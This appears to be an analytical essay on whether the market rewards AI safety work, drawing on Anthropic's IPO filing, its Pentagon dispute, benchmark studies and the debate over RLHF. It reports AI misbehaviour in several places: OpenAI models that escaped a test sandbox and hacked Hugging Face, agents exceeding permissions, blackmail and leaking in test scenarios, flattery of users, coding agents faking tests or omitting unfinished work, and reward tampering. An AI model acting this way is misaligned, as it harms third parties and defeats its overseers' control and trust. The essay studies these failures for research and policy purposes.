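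Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, treats misbehaving models as an operational risk that grows as agents get more freedom and access. Misbehavior could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation, more spending on security, slower sales and a loss of trust among businesses. Rolfes also notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. A company known for safety has more to lose from a failure than one without that reputation, which strengthens its incentive to prevent failures, but the reputation is worth money only while customers care about safety.

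In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counts harms to the public only where they might become costs to the company. For instance, Anthropic warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI's dangers against it in court. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention workers losing their skills. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, has built a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills faded because of reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label toxic content. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms like these.

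The criticism of the prospectus shows what the market leaves out. It is a little unfair, because a prospectus is legally meant to address investors, and the company's list does include job losses and the concentration of power. But none of the three people in Chakravorti's examples had to be a customer of the company whose system harmed them. The Dutch and Polish governments have a domestic reason to prevent such harms, while an American government that counts only its own residents has no such reason to protect the Kenyan worker.

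Chakravorti also argues that some of these costs will eventually reach shareholders. If customers save money only because nobody checks the AI's work, they will save less once someone has to. That may be right for businesses that check their own work, but a third party who never learns that an algorithm judged them will not seek compensation.

Anthropic has an unusual corporate structure, so its spending on safety may be a poor measure of what the market rewards. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files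 Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the filing as a sign that the company would not slow its development alone, although a month later it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If he is right about the tone, Anthropic apparently expects investors to pay less for its shares because of costly safety work, since companies tend to advertise what they think is profitable.

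### The dispute with the Pentagon

Some customers object to safety limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out two things: autonomous killing in war and the large-scale surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon as Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the sequence:

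- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term.
- Anthropic refused on 26 February.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant risk to its supply chain.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump also said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain decision, two to one. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. She adds that, according to the prospectus, the dispute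 could seriously harm the company's reputation whoever wins, and could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The two limits protect people whom a government might watch or a weapon might strike by mistake. These people don't buy Claude, and the buyer wanted the limits gone, so keeping the limits brought Anthropic a negative private return, at least from this customer. The dispute also complicates the comparison with clean air. Residents rely on their government to make the power company account for the harm to their lungs, but here the government was the customer, and it penalised a company for a limit that protected residents.

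It is harder to tell whether the dispute drove other customers away. Ramp, which manages corporate cards and spending for more than 70,000 American companies, tracks which AI providers they pay. Its figures, reported in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, after the Pentagon's decision. That month, 41 per cent of these companies paid Anthropic and 39 per cent paid OpenAI. By July the shares were almost 44 and almost 40 per cent.

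Ramp's figures do not separate any reward for taking a stand from the effect of the models' quality. Ramp's customers also lean towards technology companies, and the data leave out many large enterprises. The Pentagon's contractors, which the department's decision covers, have the most reason to avoid Claude but may hardly appear in the data. Still, the data do not support the fear that a public fight with the government would frighten off ordinary businesses.

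### Did the July 2026 hack cost OpenAI customers?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026) described as an attack by an OpenAI system on another company. During a test, two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. A week later OpenAI added that its agent had also got into accounts on four other public services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

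If the market punished unsafe behaviour in general, it should have punished the Hugging Face hack, because the hack was public and serious, and no outside attacker had directed the models. The headline of Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so even tens of millions would be a small expense for a company of similar size.

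Customers did not visibly leave OpenAI. In Ramp's data, OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, and *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported the same in late August. A separate survey that month asked businesses which platform they mainly used to build AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The survey shows OpenAI's position after the hack, but not whether it had lost ground. Businesses did not turn away from AI in general either, as total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose to a new high in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

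Businesses' plans to spend on OpenAI had weakened in a different survey, but Futurum Group's *So This Is How AIs Attack* rules this out as evidence of a penalty for the hack. The decline had been going on for most of three years, and the latest survey round took place around 1 July, about three weeks before anyone outside knew of the hack.

The figures may also understate how customers reacted to the hack. Ramp's July numbers cover at most ten days after the disclosure, and large companies take months to change supplier. OpenAI might also have grown faster without the hack. But a large loss of customers would probably have shown up by the end of August, and none did.

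Businesses seem to have responded to the product. Ramp's economist credited OpenAI's gains to GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong new model, and blamed Anthropic's weaker results on its top model, Fable 5, which was expensive and came with rules on keeping customers' data. Сизов reports that Anthropic annoyed some users by telling them it had to store their data for 30 days. Stored records help a company trace misuse, so the rule may be a safeguard that drove away more business than a hacking incident did. However, the economist attributed the rule to regulators, and the data don't separate its effect from that of the high price.

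The lack of a penalty fits Tsoy's account, in which client companies pay for safety because they suffer when a model misbehaves. The July test harmed Hugging Face and a few other services, but a business that used OpenAI's models to answer emails lost nothing. Its managers could also tell themselves that the failure happened in a laboratory test, under conditions unlike those in their own office.

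Customers who did care about safety had few alternatives. After the hack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done the same thing, Fortune reported. When every leading supplier has the same fault, customers can't punish one by switching to another. Many people praised OpenAI for its openness about the incident, which gives companies some reason to disclose failures but not necessarily to prevent them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune he was "not really sure" why any leading lab wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he considered basic practice. Hugging Face was the victim of the hack, but it could not withhold revenue from OpenAI as an unhappy customer could.

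## Where commercial safety and catastrophe prevention come apart

Co-benefits reduce free-riding on AI safety only if the work that customers pay for also lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Burning less coal both cleans the air and cuts carbon emissions. But a company can often make a chatbot more pleasant and reliable without lowering the risk of catastrophe, and some improvements may even increase that risk.

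### Filters on the output

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks unacceptable ones before the user sees them. If a model writes something abusive in one conversation in 1,000 and the filter catches 95 per cent of these cases, users see abuse in one conversation in 20,000, but the model writes it as often as before. Similarly, a scrubber on a coal plant removes the sulphur dioxide that people complain about but leaves the carbon dioxide.

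A filter helps more than this comparison suggests when the answer itself is dangerous. If it blocks instructions for making a pathogen, the person who asked doesn't get them, even if the model wrote them. It helps much less against loss of control, because a model that worked against its developers could do so through code or plans that look harmless.

A model can behave very differently from the product built on it. After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI designed a test that sets a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

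Some safety researchers think that RLHF works like a filter too. It trains away behaviour that looks bad to the people judging, so any bad behaviour that remains may look fine, and developers lose the symptoms that would have made them look deeper. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the raw problem, that developers without RLHF would have used cruder patches, and that it is too optimistic to expect superficial problems to force people into deep fixes. He is probably right about the patches, but this weakens the argument from co-benefits because it suggests that a company under commercial pressure will stop at the first fix that satisfies its customers.

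### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also raise its safety scores simply by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how many of the tests that researchers use for safety measure anything besides general ability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and common sense.
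2. They combined these into one ability score for each model, using a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the rankings are identical, zero that they are unrelated, and minus 100 that one is the reverse of the other.

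The tests of ability agreed with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety test with a similar figure tells a buyer little that an ability test would not. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40 per cent as low. In every row below, a higher score on the test means a safer model:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral wrongs | 82% |
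| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would like | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that elicit harmful help | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with models' ability. Customers pay for ability, so a company that cared only about sales would still improve on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and could advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The gains are real, since a model with fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, but they come from work the company would have done anyway. On the tests towards the bottom of the table,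 more capable models score worse. This is expected for the weapons test, because a model that knows more biology also knows more about pathogens, so a model can make fewer mistakes and still become more dangerous.

The choice of formula can also hide whether a model is better calibrated or just more accurate. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, also improves when the model gets more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent across the language models. The correlation was only 20 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

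The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete and small by today's standards, but later measurements also do not show that more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, compared its results with a public ranking based on users' votes between chatbots. The correlation was about 10 per cent, so the models that users liked best were barely safer than the rest.

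Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured each model's knowledge with two exams. More knowledgeable models tended to do better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding behaviour such as blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the link had really weakened.

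Differences between developers were clearer. One Mistral model chose blackmail or leaking in 85 per cent of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 per cent. After allowing for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in the models' rankings on this test and more than half on a test of jailbreaks. These shares are rough because there were only a few models from each company, but they suggest that safety depends on choices that differ between developers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, similarly concludes that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than would be expected from growth in ability.

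Wang and colleagues also found that simple tricks or a lack of ability can produce good safety scores. In one test, a model reads records of an agent's work and decides which are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that made a real attempt. In another test, the agent is asked to do harmful tasks, and a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the best safety score of 18 models and the second-lowest score on an advanced science exam, so part of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

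### Customers who prefer flattery

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

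OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it released the model based on the users' response. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

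For those few days, the signals that companies normally use to learn what customers want led OpenAI to make its product worse. The quick reversal shows that OpenAI also had reasons to avoid flattery, including its reputation and its published principles. But the reversal depended on people noticing the problem, and gushing praise is easier to notice than a slight tendency to take the user's side.

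Experiments confirm that many users like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more certain they had been right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

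In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants each talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected from random choice. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

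The preference has limits, because nearly half of the 500 chose something else. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which flattery lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found it fake. The preference is also probably weaker for a business buying an agent to process invoices.

Flattery alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it matters for catastrophic risk because companies also use people's approval to train models to be honest and to accept oversight. A model that learns to say what its judges like may do the same when they ask whether it is safe.

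### Guessing

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or make one up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes questions the model gets right, so the rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

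In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22 questions in 100 wrong and left about 10 unanswered or partly answered, so its hallucination rate was roughly 70 per cent (22 of the 32 it didn't get right). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, which imply about 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. A customer who can check every answer may prefer Fable, but one who can't would do better with either Gemini model.

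Customers do not seem to insist on restraint. GPT-5.6 Sol was popular with businesses that summer even though it had a hallucination rate of 92 per cent on the version of the test then in use, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-6 Astra cut the rate to 51 per cent and answered 4 per cent more of the questions correctly, so OpenAI did not have to give up knowledge to make the model more honest.

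Progress has nevertheless been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later the best score was 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent in the firm's main ranking of models and avoiding hallucinations 5 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon scores about two points more than Fable 5.1 on these two parts together, so a company that wants to climb the ranking has a reason to make its model admit ignorance.

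Companies have a commercial incentive to make models honest, at least on questions where someone knows the correct answer. Nobody knows the answers to questions such as whether a new training method has made a model trustworthy, so a company that asks a model for help with them will find it hard to tell a confident guess from knowledge.

### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Safety work that improves a product can also hasten dangerous systems by attracting investment to the industry. The main dispute about this concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and therefore deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. That success set off a race between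 Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Habryka estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, which leaves less time to learn how to control AI.

Christiano thinks RLHF mattered much less. He says training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. OpenAI had already sold two similar models, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, and he judges the difference between them real but modest. He attributes ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its easy access and the public's failure to notice how good the earlier models had become.

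Habryka answered with the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. He believed, based on another forum member's guess, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. If so, the example suggests that the product was not commercially viable without RLHF, though Sydney's behaviour may have had other causes.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement when they estimated amounts. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that a lasting increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than a week. Habryka thought this money sped up powerful AI three to five times as much as the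 average dollar, which would raise one or two weeks to three to ten. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All these numbers are guesses that nobody can test directly.

Christiano also doubts that slowing AI by withholding RLHF would have helped much, because he thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer and then scaled it up more abruptly when they realised their mistake. He would rather see powerful AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because spending would have less room to jump suddenly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. This is a reasonable case for not hiding a useful method, but it depends on people using the extra warning to do safety work, and a commercial race may leave them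 little time for it.

Christiano's defence makes it harder to use RLHF as the leading example of a co-benefit. If RLHF had little commercial value, it did little to speed up AI, but it also gave companies little selfish reason to do alignment work. If customers valued it as highly as the comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 suggest, the private return was large and the acceleration probably was too. Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work changed nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing AI. Christiano replied that developing a method earlier or differently still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but the harm and the benefits have to be judged using the same estimate of RLHF's importance.

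### The energy rebound

Energy economists use the term "rebound effect" for savings that people lose by using more. Suppose someone drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 10 litres per 100 kilometres, and replaces it with one that burns 8. The expected saving is 200 litres. But each kilometre is now cheaper, so the owner drives 11,000 kilometres and burns 880 litres. The actual saving is 120 litres, 40 per cent less than expected. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, which would be a rebound of more than 100 per cent.

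AI agents could follow the same pattern. If safety work halves serious failures per task and businesses then give agents twice as many tasks, the total stays the same. Reliability encourages businesses to assign more tasks, and OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra's better alignment as a reason to delegate to it with more confidence.

Commercial alignment work is more like insulation or an efficient machine than like closing a coal plant. Insulation and efficient machines lower the cost of something people want, so people buy more of it and some of the climate benefit is lost. The cleaner air from closing a coal plant has no such effect, because it doesn't make coal cheaper to burn.

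Counting failures may understate the rebound for AI. Every litre of petrol does the same harm to the climate, but money from better AI products also pays for more capable models, and one of those might do damage that thousands of weaker models could not. A one-off speed-up may do little harm, however. If powerful AI arrives a week earlier, the world loses roughly a week of preparation, and Christiano argues that little work to reduce AI risk was happening in a typical week of 2018. Losing a week does more harm once many people are doing that work.

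### Can small fixes teach people to prevent large failures?

Christiano worked on RLHF because he expected its basic version to fail eventually and wanted researchers to be able to study what came next. Many more ambitious proposals for controlling AI also use a reward learned from judgements that are expensive to collect. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. He writes that before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on such judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the harder problems beyond it. Most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, and researchers who build a system learn things about its failures that they could not learn from argument alone.

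On this view, a company that fixes faked test results for its customers is also training people and developing tools for when a model fakes something far more important. Christiano does not claim this happens automatically, and he thinks work on RLHF needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He is most interested in failures where the people judging can't easily tell good work from bad, and in cases where a model seems to have information it isn't reporting. The coding agents that leave unfinished work out of their reports are a commercial example of the second kind.

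A commenter on his essay gives a reason for doubt. In the commenter's example, Alice trains an AI agent that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward. She adds a penalty whenever the agent gets close to being able to tamper, and the tampering stops. Bob objects that a more capable agent will pick up the necessary knowledge while doing innocent things, and will be able to plan the tampering without ever having come close enough to trigger the penalty. Alice may therefore learn nothing from her fix about how to prevent tampering by the more capable agents that matter most.

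Wang and colleagues' results are a rough test of whether one kind of safety carries over to another. After allowing for differences in knowledge, models that carried out fewer harmful tasks also resisted jailbreaks better, with a correlation of 72 per cent. These two measures are closely related, since both test whether a model helps with harmful requests. The correlation between refusing harmful tasks and avoiding blackmail or leaks was only 13 per cent. Resistance to prompt injection, which customers have an obvious reason to pay for, had a correlation of 28 per cent with avoiding blackmail or leaks. Both weak correlations could be due to chance, but with about 20 models the study could also have missed a moderate link. It compared finished models from different companies, so it does not show what happens to a single model when its developer fixes one fault.

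An experiment on a single model would give better evidence. Researchers could train one copy to stop faking test results and give another copy the same amount of ordinary coding practice. They would then put both in situations that no customer sees, such as a chance to sabotage safety research or switch off a monitor. If the first copy misbehaved less often and the two were equally capable, the commercial fix would have carried over. They would also need to check that neither copy recognised the situation as a test, since a model that did might behave well only during the test.

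Repeating the experiment on larger models would matter most. Chen and colleagues' fixes held up on somewhat larger models, but only for the failures they were designed to reduce, and nobody would call those models dangerous. If a fix for faked tests also reduced sabotage in small models, but the effect faded as models grew, the fix would offer little protection against the systems people fear. If the effect held or strengthened, companies would help prevent catastrophe whenever they fixed their customers' complaints.

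## Safety work with no commercial payoff

A company that stops its coding agent from faking test results has a better agent to sell. Other safety work gives its developer no such commercial benefit, even when it succeeds, and five obstacles explain most of these cases.

### Five obstacles to a private return

Customers often can't see the benefit of safety work. Suppose two companies sell equally capable agents, and one has spent $50 million ensuring its agent would never sabotage a research project. Both agents behave well in the customer's office, so the customer buys the cheaper one. Even a customer willing to pay more for safety would struggle to tell which agent is safer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment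 tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the tests.

Some safety work benefits a company only by averting a disaster, and an averted disaster does not appear in the company's accounts. If a careless company has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster each year, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, it will look better run than a careful competitor throughout that time, because it has spent less.

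Rivals can copy a safety method once its inventor publishes it, so the inventor pays for the research without gaining a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats this copying as the aim and describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He does see a private return in recruitment, since many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. Recruitment can only reward practices that job candidates have heard of, and the advantage shrinks as rivals adopt the same practices.

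Some safety work delays or restricts sales. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to break into computers also blocks some security engineers who would pay for that help. A company that holds back a finished model for two months loses two months of sales, and its rivals may win over its customers in that time.

Finally, a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. On average it saves the world $1 billion a year. A company worth $100 billion can lose only $100 billion, so the measure saves its owners an average of just $100 million a year, which is less than it costs them.

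### How eight kinds of work fare

The table applies these obstacles to eight kinds of safety work. Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model to try to work out how it reasons. A deliberately misaligned test model, or "model organism", is a fairly simple model that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can try out safety methods on it, much as biologists experiment on mice. A mathematically guaranteed design comes with a proof that its risk stays below a chosen level.

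"Yes" means the obstacle applies. The entries are rough judgements, many of them drawing on the analysis of corporate incentives in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024).

| Work | Customers can't see the benefit | Pays off only by averting a disaster | Rivals can copy it | Delays or restricts sales | Harm exceeds what the company could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
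| Deliberately misaligned test models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety of many interacting AI systems | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mathematically guaranteed designs | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Misuse filters | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model files from theft | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
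| Interpretability | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Delaying a release | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft brings the clearest private return. Training is very expensive, and a thief gets the result for nothing, so a company would guard the weights even if it worried only about competitors. But a thief could also use the model to attack hospitals or banks. The company wouldn't bear most of that damage, so it will probably spend less on security than the public would want.

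Interpretability research has a less certain return. Delaney and colleagues expect few customers to notice it, but good work impresses the engineers whom companies want to hire, and understanding its models better may help a company improve them. Several governments are also considering rules that would require companies to explain automated decisions.

Misuse filters spare a company some embarrassment, but they mostly protect third parties, and they annoy some paying customers. Companies tend to keep the details of the filters secret to stop attackers from bypassing them, which also makes the filters harder for rivals to copy. Tests for dangerous capabilities give a company evidence to show regulators, but a company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass.

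Making interacting AI systems safe would have everyday uses, because businesses want their agents to cooperate with other people's. But when a loss comes from the interaction between systems rather than from any one of them, blame is hard to assign, and no developer has much reason to prevent it. In 2010, for example, unexpected interactions between trading algorithms contributed to a "flash crash" that briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market.

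Guaranteed designs are unusual because a company can show customers a mathematical proof. But Delaney and colleagues expect such systems to be simpler and less capable than others at first, so most customers would probably buy something else.

Delaying a release is the only entry in the table that is certain to reduce sales immediately. Rivals can benefit without delaying their own releases, because they can keep selling.

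### What companies were expected to neglect

Delaney and colleagues wanted to show governments and donors which safety research companies were unlikely to do themselves. They divided technical safety research into 11 categories, then searched the companies' websites and a large online archive for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each of the 80 papers they found in the category that fitted best, and considered whether each category of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They describe the gain in usefulness as a possible "co-benefit", with RLHF as the example.

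Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving training on human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 about safety tests. The other seven kinds of work accounted for the remaining 11 papers.

Commercial value explains much of this pattern, but not all. Human feedback, the work that most obviously improves products, ranked first. Interpretability ranked second despite a much weaker commercial return, and Anthropic wrote most of those papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than its incentives.

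They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas:

- **Deliberately misaligned test models** (one paper). Publicity about a model that someone trained to deceive could alarm people and encourage regulation. If a company's own experiments reveal how its products might be unsafe, a court may also be more likely to find it negligent after an accident. The private return could therefore be negative.
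- **Safety of interacting systems** (no papers). Nobody knows whom to blame when such systems fail together, although companies will need agents that work well with others.
- **Safety by design** (two papers), which includes mathematical guarantees. Companies have little reason to fund an uncertain, long-term alternative while their existing methods still work well.

They expected companies to do more on other neglected subjects, including honesty, power seeking and control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. There were no papers on control, but they saw nothing in it that conflicted with companies' interests.

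Counting papers misses research that companies keep private. A company has good reason to hide a safety method that also improves its product, so the count probably understates commercially useful work more than work without a payoff. The real imbalance may therefore be larger than the one in the 80 papers. The analysis also leaves out how promising each area was, and a company may ignore a line of research because it is unlikely to succeed.

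Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and one of its four arguments draws on experience with training processes that the company deliberately designed to be adversarial. Such experiments are close to research on misaligned test models, so the forecast of neglect looks wrong for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the method. Companies that publish a case for their models' safety also have a use for such experiments, but this incentive was weaker in 2024.

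The forecast of more work on control looks right. The same report describes how Claude is monitored inside the company, with isolated environments and automatic checks that can block an action. Anthropic researchers also worked on power seeking and deception in the August study of ten measurable failures.

The report is also consistent with the expected neglect of the other two areas. It covers catastrophes from misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical or biological weapons, but not from interactions between many companies' systems. Its case on misalignment relies on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models, and includes no mathematical guarantee. But one company's risk report is weak evidence about all the research at three companies, and Google DeepMind, which already had a team working on interacting systems, could look quite different.

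### Harms that appear after release

Commercial incentives can also leave gaps in research on products that people already use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation.

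Only 4 per cent of the companies' safety papers dealt with these high-stakes subjects. The companies focused increasingly on aligning and testing models before release, while universities had come to do almost all the research on bias.

Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' incentives. A company that studies how its chatbot affects users may find something that puts off customers, attracts regulators or helps someone sue. They cite lawsuits accusing Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The companies also hold the records of what users ask and what the models answer, so outsiders can't easily do the research.

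However, the universities' share was only 6 per cent, which suggests that incentives are not the whole explanation. Academics have no product to protect, though a lack of data may limit their research. The keyword search could also have missed papers that described the same problems in other words.

The 4 per cent covers subjects with very different commercial incentives. It includes false answers, where companies have since made large improvements because customers want accuracy. They may have published little about this work to keep it from competitors. Persuasive and addictive features are a more worrying gap, since a company can earn more when people find its chatbot hard to stop using. Even successful research on this problem could reduce sales.

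### Costly steps that companies took anyway

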